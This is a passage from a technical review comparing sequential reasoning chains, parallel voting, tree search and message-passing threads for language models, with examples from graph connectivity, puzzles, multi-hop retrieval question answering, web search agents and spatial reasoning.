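Majority voting cannot help here because each chain does no better than chance. Together, the chains may have looked up every vertex in the graph, but a vote combines only their final answers.

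### Guessing at junctions

Even a chain long enough to reach the target can fail. To show this, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a "bridge graph", a row of d junctions with two routes from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l. The model starts at one end and may query only vertices it has already come across. It can't tell the short route from the long one until it has followed one for l steps.

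The shortest path takes l × d steps. A chain with only that many queries has to guess right at all d junctions, so its chance of reaching the target is at most 1/2ᵈ. With ten junctions, that is 1 in 1,024. If a chain that fails picks a target at random, a majority vote needs about 200,000 chains to be right two thirds of the time. If a program can recognise a valid path, best-of-N needs about 400 chains for the same accuracy. Each extra junction multiplies the number of chains by four for majority vote and by two for best-of-N.

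The theorem also covers longer chains. If each chain's budget is a fixed fraction below 1.5 × l × d queries, its advantage over a coin flip shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, and voting needs exponentially many chains. A single chain with slightly more than 2 × l × d queries can try the routes in turn, and its chance of success approaches 100% as the number of junctions grows.

A real transformer might avoid some guesses by looking ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs transformers with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, for k of at least 3, so four layers can look 3 steps ahead and ten layers can look 129. A model with enough layers could therefore see where short branches lead before choosing one. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may not find them.

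### The assumption behind the theorem

Nobody has proved that transformers are restricted to queries of this kind, so Mirtaheri and colleagues prove another result that applies to transformers directly, but only to chains whose length stays fixed as the graph grows. On some graphs, a majority vote over such chains does hardly better than chance, even if the number of chains grows polynomially with the graph's size. A single chain whose length grows polynomially can solve every case.

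The proof assumes that the complexity class TC⁰ does not contain the class L. L consists of the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Deciding whether two vertices are connected is one of the hardest problems in L, so the assumption means that no such circuits can decide this for arbitrarily large graphs. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but it remains unproved.

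A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so a TC⁰ circuit can simulate the generation of one token. A fixed number of tokens only multiplies the depth by a constant, and the vote adds one more layer. If voting over short chains solved the task, a fixed-depth circuit could solve it too, which would contradict the assumption.

The theorem shows that connectivity is hard for isolated short chains, but it doesn't rule out fast parallel solutions in which workers share results. If one worker knows that A leads to B and another that B leads to C, they can combine these to link A to C. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes how repeating this doubles the distance covered in each round, so a path of 1,000 steps takes ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve connectivity without a chain of thought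 if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes repeatedly according to eight simple rules. If another widely believed assumption is true, predicting a distant row in general requires working through a long sequence of earlier ones. Even then, many individual cases may be easy, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

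### Tests on small and large models

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with up to five junctions and a dead end at each junction. They trained one model to write the shortest path. They trained two others on depth-first search, which backtracks when a branch fails. One of these learned to write only the path that the search eventually found, and the other learned to write every vertex that the search visited, including those on wrong branches.

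With five junctions, the third model found a valid route to the target every time. The second succeeded on 11.2% of the graphs and the shortest-path model on none. The shortest-path model behaved as if it chose at random. There are three branches at the start and four untried ones at each later junction, so a random walker finds the shortest path with probability

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

which is 1 in 768 for five junctions. Sampling many short chains and checking them raised accuracy about as fast as this formula predicts. For the model trained on full searches, one longer chain was more accurate than several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

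Models can also learn to write longer chains without examples of full searches. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the second type of model, trained on graphs with three junctions, and trained it further on its own successful chains. After four rounds, its success rate rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains also became longer, because some of the successful ones included backtracking not found in the original training data.

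The researchers then tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 32 relabelled copies of a small bridge graph. The model wrote up to 64 chains for each copy. The researchers cut the chains off at various lengths, forced the model to answer from each one, and took a majority vote of the answers. Accuracy stayed near chance until the chains reached roughly 1,000 tokens, however many were included in the vote. Voting helped only beyond that length. Two other 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and s1, showed the same pattern.

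The threshold of 1,000 tokens partly reflects the many tokens the models spent describing their approach before starting. A model can do better when it is given its limit in advance. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and specified how many words it should write. On graphs of 101 vertices, its answers about whether a path existed were almost always right when it wrote 200 words, but less accurate with 50 or 100.

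Some minimum chain length still seems unavoidable. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of a transformer, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. When GPT-5.2 could reason freely, its token use grew roughly in proportion to the graph's size. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a similar lower bound for a more restricted type of transformer, without relying on unproved assumptions about circuits.

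Sequential compute also has an advantage outside graph problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 12B on carrying out long series of steps. Majority voting among answers written without reasoning improved its results only slightly, while a chain of thought with the same number of tokens improved them substantially.

Voting over short chains can be more accurate than one longer chain when the short chains are usually right and make different mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which a short chain fails 16% of the time and lengthening the chain can lower that rate to 8% at best. If the short chains fail independently, a large enough vote is almost always right. If they all succeed or fail together in a fifth of cases, the vote's failure rate can still fall to about 3%. If they do so in half of cases, it stays just above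 8%, and the longer chain is slightly more accurate.

### Tree search on the bridge graph

The lower bounds for the bridge graph apply to independent short chains. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search instead keep extending promising chains until they reach an answer.

On the bridge graph, for example, a search could follow every branch from a junction at once and drop the others as soon as one reaches the next junction. The short route always arrives first. Each later junction has three untried branches (the two routes forward and the long route back), so the search never needs to follow more than three chains at once.

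With ten junctions and short routes of three steps, tree search takes 30 rounds and fewer than 90 queries. A single chain that backtracks takes about 60 queries, one after another. Tree search therefore halves the waiting time here but uses more computation. Both methods need far less computation than hundreds of independent chains of 30 queries each.

This search needs an evaluator that recognises a junction, which is easy because a junction has more than two neighbours. In most reasoning problems, it is much harder to tell which branch has made progress. On the graph with two plain paths, there are no branches to choose between, so a search from the start also has to follow the whole path.

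### Backtracking on CountDown and Sudoku

On the bridge graph, depth-first search is an effective strategy to imitate. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested backtracking on two puzzles where the best search strategy is less obvious.

CountDown is the Game of 24 with a different target for each puzzle. Qin and colleagues count 1,152 possible search paths for four starting numbers. (The earlier count of 9,216 for the Game of 24 treats 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 as different steps.) The Sudoku puzzles were hard 9 × 9 grids with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, so the search is much deeper and has far more possibilities.

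For each puzzle, the researchers trained two small transformers from scratch. The backtracking model learned from complete depth-first searches, including the wrong turns, and wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model learned only from correct solutions. It wrote many independent answers, and a program checked whether any of them was right. The main models had 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku, and each test used 200 new puzzles.

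At all four model sizes tested, from 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model solved more CountDown puzzles and the backtracking model solved more Sudokus when both used equal computation. On CountDown, the gap widened with size because only the direct model improved. On Sudoku, both models improved with size, but the backtracking model's lead shrank as the models were given more computation.

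Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to search depth. A CountDown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku leaves about 60 cells to fill. If a direct model got each step right 95% of the time, it would complete three steps 86% of the time but 60 steps only 5% of the time.

To test this explanation, they made a deeper CountDown by joining two puzzles. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

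The direct model's success on CountDown also depends on having a perfect checker. When Qin and colleagues replaced the checker with a majority vote, the model's accuracy was about the same as with one attempt. Voting was at some disadvantage because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the votes.

### Why backtracking did worse on CountDown

The backtracking model trailed the direct model on CountDown partly because it copied an inefficient search. The depth-first search that produced its training data solved only 57% of the puzzles, because it sometimes discarded the branch that contained the solution. The backtracking model also tended to need many attempts on puzzles where this search made many mistakes. The direct model had no search to copy, and it needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved. Training the backtracking model on a mixture of 32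 search strategies helped, but the model still did not overtake the direct model.

The other reason is that the model wrote out steps it could have worked out internally. When Qin and colleagues removed the last step before each result from the training searches, the backtracking model solved 124 of 200 puzzles within 4,096 tokens, up from 102, which brought it roughly level with the direct model. However, the model trained on the shortened searches failed on 19 puzzles that the original had solved.

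Reinforcement learning also improved backtracking. Qin and colleagues trained both CountDown models further on the same puzzles, now rewarding correct answers instead of imitation. At the largest budget, the backtracking model's accuracy rose from 51% to nearly 70%. It also followed the original search less closely, which suggests it had found better strategies of its own.

Reinforcement learning made the direct model much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, raising its success rate to just over 40%. The puzzles it now solved at once were ones it could already solve within 64 attempts, so it had become more reliable on those puzzles. But training also weakened its parallel search. Its answers became less varied, so additional attempts helped less than before.

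These models are tiny, and both puzzles have exact rules. Reasoning models learn to backtrack largely through reinforcement learning, so the results after reinforcement learning are probably a better guide to such models than the results from imitation alone.

### The cost of a long context

A long chain takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because each new token attends to all the earlier tokens in its own chain. Qin and colleagues estimate the computation for N chains of T tokens as

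N × K × [ F × T + d × T(T + 1)/2 ]

Here K is the number of layers, F is the fixed amount of work per token in each layer, and d is the width of the model's internal vectors. The factor T(T + 1)/2 is the sum 1 + 2 + … + T, since the first token attends to one position, the second to two, and so on.

In the 17-million-parameter model, F is about 2.2 million and d is 512. By this formula, one chain of 4,096 tokens takes 43% more computation than 16 chains of 256 tokens. Making the long chain ten times longer would multiply its computation by about 39. In larger models, F is larger relative to d, so the quadratic term matters only for longer chains.

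The quadratic term also affects tree search, because each surviving chain keeps its full context. Sharing a prefix between branches avoids processing it again for each one, but new tokens still attend to it.

### Threads that exchange messages

Independent chains have short contexts but cannot share what they find. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, try to avoid this problem with message-passing language models. The model can write a command to start new threads, each with its own context. Other commands send a message to particular threads, wait for a message or stop the thread. A program carries out the commands while the threads generate text in parallel.

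The main comparison is with fork-join reasoning, in which a parent thread starts several temporary threads, waits for all of them to finish and combines their results. If the task needs another round, the parent must pass everything relevant to a new set of threads. In message passing, threads keep their contexts and communicate directly with one another.

This can greatly reduce the longest context that any thread needs. Suppose a task takes R rounds with W workers, and each worker needs messages of at most m tokens from k others. The longest context then grows at most in proportion to:

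- R × W × k × m for a single chain
- R × W × m for fork-join
- R × k × m for message passing

The result assumes that a worker's own reasoning grows in proportion to the messages it receives. The saving is largest when each worker needs messages from only a few others.

For Sudoku, the researchers assigned one thread to each cell. Each thread lists the values its cell can still take. If only one remains, the thread sends that value to the cells in the same row, column and box, and stops. Otherwise it waits for more messages. A 25 × 25 puzzle has 625 threads, but each needs messages from only 64 others.

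They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 puzzles of each size. The table also includes GPT-5 Pro, a general model from 2025, which they tested on 20 puzzles per size without tools.

| Method | 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 | 16 × 16 | 25 × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 100% | 100% | 92% | 72% |
| Fork-join | 100% | 93% | too large to train | too large to train |
| Single chain | 99% | too large to train | too large to train | too large to train |
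| GPT-5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 45% | 20% |

On 9 × 9 puzzles, message passing took 15 seconds on average and fork-join took 60. The comparison with GPT-5 Pro is less informative, because the small model had learned a procedure designed for these puzzles.

Liu, Arora and colleagues also included only puzzles that a solver can finish without guessing, by repeatedly filling in a cell that has only one possible value. The hard Sudokus that Qin and colleagues used often required guessing and sometimes backtracking. The message-passing result therefore shows that threads can share deductions efficiently, but it doesn't test whether they can search.

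The second task, 3-SAT, does involve search. The model has to make each variable in a formula true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must hold. A thread first works out any values that the clauses force. If that doesn't settle the formula, the thread picks a variable and starts two new threads, one for each value. As soon as one reports a solution, the parent can stop the other and pass the result up the tree, whereas a fork-join parent has to wait for both.

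Message passing was faster on average than fork-join at every formula size tested from 8 to 20 variables. It saved the most time when one branch was much larger than the other. Accuracy was about the same, and on 20-variable formulas it was 85% for message passing and 86% for fork-join. A single chain was just as accurate on small formulas but ran out of context beyond 12 variables. Early stopping cannot help when a formula has no solution, because the search has to rule out every branch.

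Larger models can use the same commands without special training. Liu, Arora and colleagues prompted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to split long documents among threads that a parent thread could query repeatedly. It answered 46.5% of questions correctly and took 102 seconds per question, while a fork-join system answered 46.7% correctly and took 224 seconds.

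## Multi-hop question answering with retrieval

Deciding which of two targets is connected to a start vertex is a simplified model of multi-hop question answering. Answering a multi-hop question requires several facts, usually from different documents, and one fact often determines what to look up next. Language models commonly answer such questions with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds documents and software adds them to the model's context.

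Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over sub-questions has usually outperformed methods that retrieve once or follow a single chain, but it has also used many more model calls. A search that keeps only one chain has performed nearly as well as MCTS.

### How one wrong entity misleads later retrieval

*Zero-Shot Multi-Hop Question Answering via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a question that asks who is president of the newly independent country that shared a Commission of Truth and Friendship with the country that made the film *Arisan!*. The paper's tree shows a slightly shortened version of a correct path, along with the path taken by an existing method, Decomposed Prompting.

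```
Who is the president of the newly independent country?
├─ Which country made Arisan!? Indonesia
│  └─ Which country shared the commission with Indonesia? East Timor
│     └─ Who is the president of East Timor? Francisco Guterres (correct)
└─ What is the newly independent country? Brazil
   └─ Who is the president of Brazil? Jair Bolsonaro (wrong)
```

The second path fails at its first step, where the model names a country before finding evidence that identifies it. Retrieval then makes the error harder to notice, because a search for the president of Brazil returns relevant, accurate documents about the wrong country. A system that only checks the latest answer against these documents would miss the error. To recover, a system has to check the choice of Brazil itself or try a different first sub-question.

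Researchers mostly use three datasets based on Wikipedia. HotpotQA contains two-hop questions written by crowdworkers, but a model can answer some of them through a shortcut. 2WikiMultihopQA combines Wikipedia text with facts from the Wikidata database, and some of its questions are comparisons, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. MuSiQue joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops in a way that makes shortcuts harder.

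Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it matches the recorded answer exactly. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Cover match counts any output that contains the recorded answer as correct.

### One simulation in RAG-Star

*RAG-Star* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies MCTS to multi-hop questions. Each node holds a sub-question, its answer, a visit count and a value. The model answers each sub-question without retrieved documents, and the system then retrieves documents only to check the answer. Jiang and colleagues chose this order because documents in the prompt can distract a model or conflict with what it learned in training.

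The search selects nodes with the UCT rule, using an exploration weight of 0.2. Suppose it has visited three first steps once each in the *Arisan!* question. The step that ends in "Indonesia" has a value of 3, the one that ends in "Brazil" has a value of 1, and the third has a value of 2. The next simulation could go as follows:

1. **Selection.** Each step gets the same exploration bonus, 0.2 × √(ln 3 / 1) = 0.21. "Indonesia" has the highest total, 3.21, so the search goes there.
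2. **Expansion.** The model writes three new sub-questions and answers them from memory. One asks which country shared the commission with Indonesia, and the model wrongly answers "Malaysia".
3. **Evaluation.** The system retrieves five documents for this sub-question, and a reward model compares them with the answer. The answer scores 3 if the documents support it, 2 if they contradict it and 1 if they do neither. Here they name East Timor, so the answer scores 2, and the system replaces "Malaysia" with "East Timor". The sub-question scores 1 because it follows logically from the earlier steps (otherwise it would score 0). The reward is the product, 2 × 1 = 2.
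4. **Backpropagation.** The new node starts with a value of 2. The value of "Indonesia" falls from 3 to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, and its visit count rises to two.

The system evaluates the other two sub-questions in the same way, and a later simulation can include a sub-question about the president of East Timor. A contradicted answer scores higher than an unverifiable one because the system can correct it and continue.

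The document check replaces the rollout, whereas the tree search in *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) keeps rollouts but does not need the correct answer. It completes each partial chain several times and measures how likely the model then is to write "No relevant information found". Partial chains with a lower average likelihood are rated better.

RAG-Star's reward measures whether documents support an answer, but not whether the answer is useful. The director of *Arisan!* is irrelevant but easy to verify, and even the correct name of Brazil's president would score 3. The exploration bonus is also small compared with the rewards. After 50 visits to the root, a step with one visit gets a bonus of 0.40, so the search will return to a step with a value of 1 only if the continuations of higher-valued steps score badly.

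### What RAG-Star gained

Jiang and colleagues tested RAG-Star on 100 questions from each dataset, with up to 50 simulations per question. These are the F1 scores with GPT-4o as the main model and GPT-4o-mini as the reward model:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56.7 | 45.7 | 24.3 | 70.0 |
| Chain of thought without retrieval | 56.8 | 53.9 | 29.6 | 37.0 |
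| Retrieve once, then answer | 63.7 | 31.2 | 20.6 | 45.0 |
| Draft an answer, retrieve, then answer | 62.0 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Star | 68.6 | 61.7 | 43.5 | 60.0 |

RAG-Star's lead was largest on MuSiQue, the dataset with the fewest shortcuts. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, it scored lower than direct answering on F1 but higher on cover match (81% against 73%). Cover match is a weak measure for these questions because a long answer can contain the right word by accident.

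RAG-Star can generate and check up to 150 sub-questions (50 simulations of three each), while the simplest baselines retrieve once or not at all. The comparison also has no baseline that uses a single reasoning chain with the same document check, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree search rather than the checking or the extra computation.

The checking seems to matter. In a separate test on 100 StrategyQA questions, cover match with GPT-4o fell from 84% to 78% when the reward model had no documents, and to 77% when the system left contradicted answers uncorrected. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same changes lowered it from 75% to 67% and 70%, respectively. Each drop is only five to eight questions. More simulations improved accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off.

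### Searching for what is still missing

Some questions require collecting separate facts more than following a chain of them. To list the release dates of all studio albums by Destiny's Child, a system needs information about five albums, and it may not initially know how many there are. RAG-Star's reward does not encourage searching for an album the system has missed.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Intricate Information Seeking*, therefore begin with a checklist of the information that the answer requires. In their method, HG-MCTS, the model writes a sub-question, searches the web and adds a summary of the most relevant page to a memory. The reward is again the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the sub-question addresses an unfinished checklist item and 0 otherwise. The second is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how fully the page answers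 the sub-question. A second search for an album that is already in the memory thus gets a reward of 0 × 2 = 0 even if the page answers the sub-question fully.

After each step, the reward model also lists the finished and remaining items. The main model uses these notes to update the checklist, for example by adding an item for each album once it has found the discography. The search stops when the checklist is complete or the search reaches a limit. The final answer draws on the whole memory, so it can include facts from different branches.

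Ren and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested what remained with GPT-4o-mini on FanOutQA, a set of questions that each require information about several people, places or things.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.4% |
| Without the score for addressing unfinished items | 57.2% |
| Without the score for the retrieved page | 56.4% |
| Without the checklist | 55.0% |
| Without the written progress notes | 54.6% |
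| Single chain without HG-MCTS | 52.6% |

The tree search without a checklist beat the single chain by 2.5 points, and adding the checklist gained another 3.4. The checklist, which showed what was missing, thus helped at least as much as branching. The chain also lacked the rewards and progress notes, so branching may not account for all of the 2.5 points.

On HotpotQA, HG-MCTS had no consistent advantage. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 41.8% exact match, while Query2doc, which drafts an answer and uses the draft to find documents, scored 44.7%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, HG-MCTS scored 52.9% and Query2doc 29.4%. Part of such gains may come from different retrieval sources, because HG-MCTS used Google Search while at least the standard RAG baseline searched a fixed Wikipedia collection.

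### Does search help more with more hops?

The results by number of hops don't show that search helps most on long questions, as would be expected if each hop can fail and the search can recover from errors. Lee and colleagues compared their MCTS method, MZQA, with IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and retrieval along a single chain. Both used GPT-3.5. The table gives F1 scores.

| Questions | Single chain (IRCoT) | MCTS (MZQA) |
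|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 2 hops | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, 2 hops | 55.4 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, 4 hops | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| MuSiQue, 2 hops | 37.9 | 40.8 |
| MuSiQue, 3 hops | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| MuSiQue, 4 hops | 16.5 | 17.1 |

The search helped most on two-hop questions and hardly at all on four-hop ones. One reason may be that Lee and colleagues limited the tree to four levels, which leaves no room for a wasted sub-question when the answer needs four. Each dataset also had only about 100 four-hop questions.

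The number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty. Comparing the birth dates of two films' directors takes four hops, but the question names both possible answers. GPT-3.5 answered 52.7% of the four-hop 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly without retrieving anything, which is about what guessing between two options would give.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed only the search algorithm.

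| Algorithm | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 62.3 | 68.1 | 32.8 |
| Keep one chain, compare five next sub-questions | 60.2 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
| Depth-first search | 60.1 | 61.5 | 31.7 |

Keeping only one chain lowered F1 by 2.1 and 3.4 points on the first two datasets but did not lower it on MuSiQue. Much of MZQA's advantage over IRCoT therefore seems to come from its prompts and from comparing sub-questions before choosing one, rather than from returning to earlier branches.

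MZQA made between 139 and 172 model calls per question. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to imitate the paths that the search chose on 100 other questions. The fine-tuned model made 13 calls per question and scored 59.6, 69.0 and 30.9 on the three datasets. Fine-tuning on IRCoT's own chains instead gave 55.3, 61.1 and 31.3, so the search produced better training data for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but not for MuSiQue.

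None of these studies compares tree search with independent chains that use the same number of model calls. Lee and colleagues report that MZQA used about as many tokens as the single-chain methods, but each prompt for those methods contained 15 worked examples, so many of their tokens went into repeating the examples instead of further reasoning.

### More steps or more votes on a knowledge graph

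In *Inference Scaled GraphRAG*, Thompson, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied sequential and parallel compute separately. Their system answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of items, such as papers and authors, and the relations between them. At each step, the model writes a short thought and an action, such as listing an item's neighbours. A program carries out the action and returns the result.

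To use more sequential compute, the researchers raised the maximum number of steps from 10 to 25 or 50. To use more parallel compute, they sampled up to 16 thoughts and actions at every step and carried out only the most common action. This parallel method is closer to a beam search of width one, with a vote as the evaluator, than to ordinary majority voting.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average scores on six groups of questions. The scores measure how close the model's answers are in meaning to the recorded answers, so they don't show what share of the answers were correct.

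| Maximum steps | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 25 | 40.1 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| 50 | 43.0 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.6 |

More steps alone added 6.53 points, while voting alone added 4.39 at best, with eight samples. The combination of 50 steps and 16 samples did best, 11.1 points above the baseline. (The baseline's six group scores average 35.6, not the reported 36.5, so all three gains may be about 0.9 points too low.)

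One sample with a limit of 50 steps used at most 50 generations and scored 43.0, while eight samples with a limit of 10 steps used at most 80 and scored 40.9. Longer chains therefore seem to have been the better use of compute, but the number of generations is only a rough measure of compute because later steps have a longer context to process and some chains finish early.

The difference was much larger with Qwen3-32B. More steps raised the score from 36.6 to 58.6, while 16 samples raised it only to 40.2. Using both raised it to 64.0.

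More steps help partly because they give the model time to finish. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching information three links away takes at least six steps, so a limit of ten leaves at most four for correcting mistakes. Voting can prevent a bad action, but it doesn't give the model more steps, and it can still select a wrong action if enough of the votes share the same mistake.

### Checking answers found on the web

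BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check. One asks for a 1992 video game and describes other games in its series, including one that appeared in a record book and one that was the first with Chinese dubbing. Finding the game could take many searches, but anyone given its name can check each clue.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 100 of these questions and measured compute by the number of search-tool calls. When GLM-4.5 gave an answer, the researchers told it to keep searching, much as *s1* used the word "Wait". Doing this once raised accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-235B improved from 8% to 18% over several rounds. Further instructions brought smaller gains and eventually lowered accuracy.

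GLM-4.5 answered 16% of questions correctly with one attempt. With 32 independent attempts, it found the correct answer at least once for 67% of questions, but a majority vote over the 32 was right only 40.8% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore had the same model check each proposed answer with its own web searches and give a confidence score. GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls on average to find an answer and 18 to check one.

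Starting from eight attempts, they compared two ways to spend more compute:

| Model and change | Extra tool calls | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, 24 more attempts | about 560 | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| GLM-4.5, check the eight answers | about 100 | 35.7% | 45% |
| Kimi K2, 24 more attempts | about 370 | about 10% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2, check the eight answers | about 77 | about 10% | 18% |

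Checking therefore gave a larger gain with about a fifth of the extra tool calls. This is the most direct comparison of resource use among these retrieval studies, though it leaves out the tokens the model writes between calls. With more attempts, longer searches and repeated checks, GLM-4.5 reached 54%.

The system checks only final answers, so it uses best-of-N selection or weighted voting rather than tree search. Zeng and colleagues suggest checking every step as future work. The advantage also depends on the task. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of web questions, the team judged checking to be nearly as hard as answering and did not use a verifier.

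### Planning the question tree once

A system can also plan all its sub-questions before retrieving anything. *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model identify what the question asks for, which entities it names and which it leaves unknown. The model then writes five trees of sub-questions, and the system keeps the most common shape, measured by depth and number of nodes.

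RT-RAG answers the questions in its tree from the bottom up. It samples five answers to each retrieval question, keeps the most common one and inserts it into the sub-questions that depend on it. The system normally needs the answers to all the branches, whereas the branches in RAG-Star are alternatives.

In one example, RT-RAG has to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored a continent's eastern coast for England. The only clue to the continent is that Ulises Solís was born there. The plan starts with Solís's birthplace, but the documents don't give it, so RT-RAG drops that sub-question and looks for the continent directly. It then finds North America, John Cabot and finally his son Sebastian. RT-RAG thus gets around the missing fact without exploring a tree of alternatives.

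With GPT-4o-mini, RT-RAG averaged an F1 of 64.9 on the three datasets, compared with 57.9 for the best competing method. In experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, most of the benefit came from small trees. Raising the maximum depth from one level to two increased F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA from 58.0 to 73.6, and allowing four levels gave 73.7. Using a single tree instead of choosing among five lowered F1 by only 0.8 to 3.1 points. The vote on shape is a crude check, because two trees of the same shape can contain different questions.

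Shi and colleagues did not compare RT-RAG with MCTS or give the competing methods equal compute. RT-RAG has higher exact-match scores than HG-MCTS with the same model, but it searched fewer than 1,900 passages per dataset, while HG-MCTS searched the web.

### Training an agent to search in one trajectory

Another approach trains a model to decide when to search again. Within a single trajectory, the model writes a query, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, studied how to train small models this way with little compute. In ordinary reinforcement learning, most early attempts find none of the necessary documents, so the model gets no reward for searching and learns to answer from memory.

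DAVID-GRPO begins training with four successful trajectories from another system. It also rewards the model for the share of required documents it finds. When no attempt at a question earns the full reward, the method takes the best attempt, cuts it after the last search that found a new required document, and has the model continue from there. For example, an attempt that finds only one of two required documents earns half the document reward, and the continuation can look for the other. This selective expansion happens during training, when the required documents are known, and the finished model needs no search tree.

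Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with 144 attempts per training step. The model averaged 22.6% exact match on six multi-hop question sets and made about three searches per question. The best competing method with the same training budget reached 11.9% and averaged fewer than one search per question.

Tree-GRPO, which branches from random points during training, stopped searching altogether on this budget and reached 10.7%. With 3,072 attempts per step, it averaged 19.1% on four of the datasets, close to DAVID-GRPO's 19.2% with 144. Choosing where to branch based on the documents already found may therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

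In a version trained on HotpotQA's own questions, removing the continuations lowered the average from 22.0% to 20.0%, and removing the document reward as well lowered it to 16.5%. Even the full version found every required document for only 31.6% of HotpotQA questions and 8.2% of MuSiQue questions. Only 2.6% of its searches on MuSiQue came after it had already found everything it needed.

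## Spatial reasoning with imagined viewpoints

Some questions about a photograph depend on a view it doesn't show, such as how a room would look after a turn to the left. MindJourney, a system from 2025, generates images of such views and uses beam search to choose which ones to generate. It raised accuracy on one set of spatial questions by about 8 points on average. Later experiments suggest that much of this gain comes from having one or two extra views, and that a long search adds little.

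### What a photograph leaves out

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Suppose it receives a photograph of a room and this question: "If I turned left by 30° and walked forward, would the bin be on my left or my right?" The model has to estimate the bin's position in three dimensions and work out how its direction from the viewer would change. A verbal chain of reasoning can include the fact that the bin is near the left edge of the photograph, but it usually omits exact angles and distances. A question about what lies behind a sofa is even harder, because the photograph doesn't show that part of the room.

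Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldMind* that longer chains of text often fail on spatial questions because words cannot supply the missing geometry. Verbal reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.2% on seven sets of spatial questions when it answered directly and 59.7% when prompted to reason first.

A good result on grid mazes is weak evidence that a method can answer viewpoint questions. A picture of a maze shows every wall, so a program can find the way out by search alone, as on the bridge graph. In a viewpoint question, the hard part is predicting what each movement would reveal.

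A world model predicts the result of an action. The world models in this section are mostly video generators that take an image and a camera movement and render what the camera would see. They can often render visible objects correctly from a slightly different angle. They fill in hidden areas with something plausible, so a rendered view behind a sofa is a guess based on other rooms.

### Two rounds of search for one question

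*Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindJourney, in which a partial chain is a sequence of camera movements. The camera can move forward by 0.25 metres or turn left or right by 9°. In each round, the search extends every chain by repeating one of these movements up to k times, which gives at most 3k candidates per chain. The search skips movements that would undo the previous one, and it limits the total distance and rotation.

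The world model renders the view at the end of each candidate chain, and the vision-language model gives the view two scores from 0 to 9, an exploration score for how useful it would be to continue from there and a helpfulness score for how much the view helps answer the question now. The search extends the two chains with the highest exploration scores and saves the most helpful views, ignoring any score below 8.

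In the bin example, suppose the bin is 20° to the left of the photograph's centre. The table shows some of the candidates, with invented scores.

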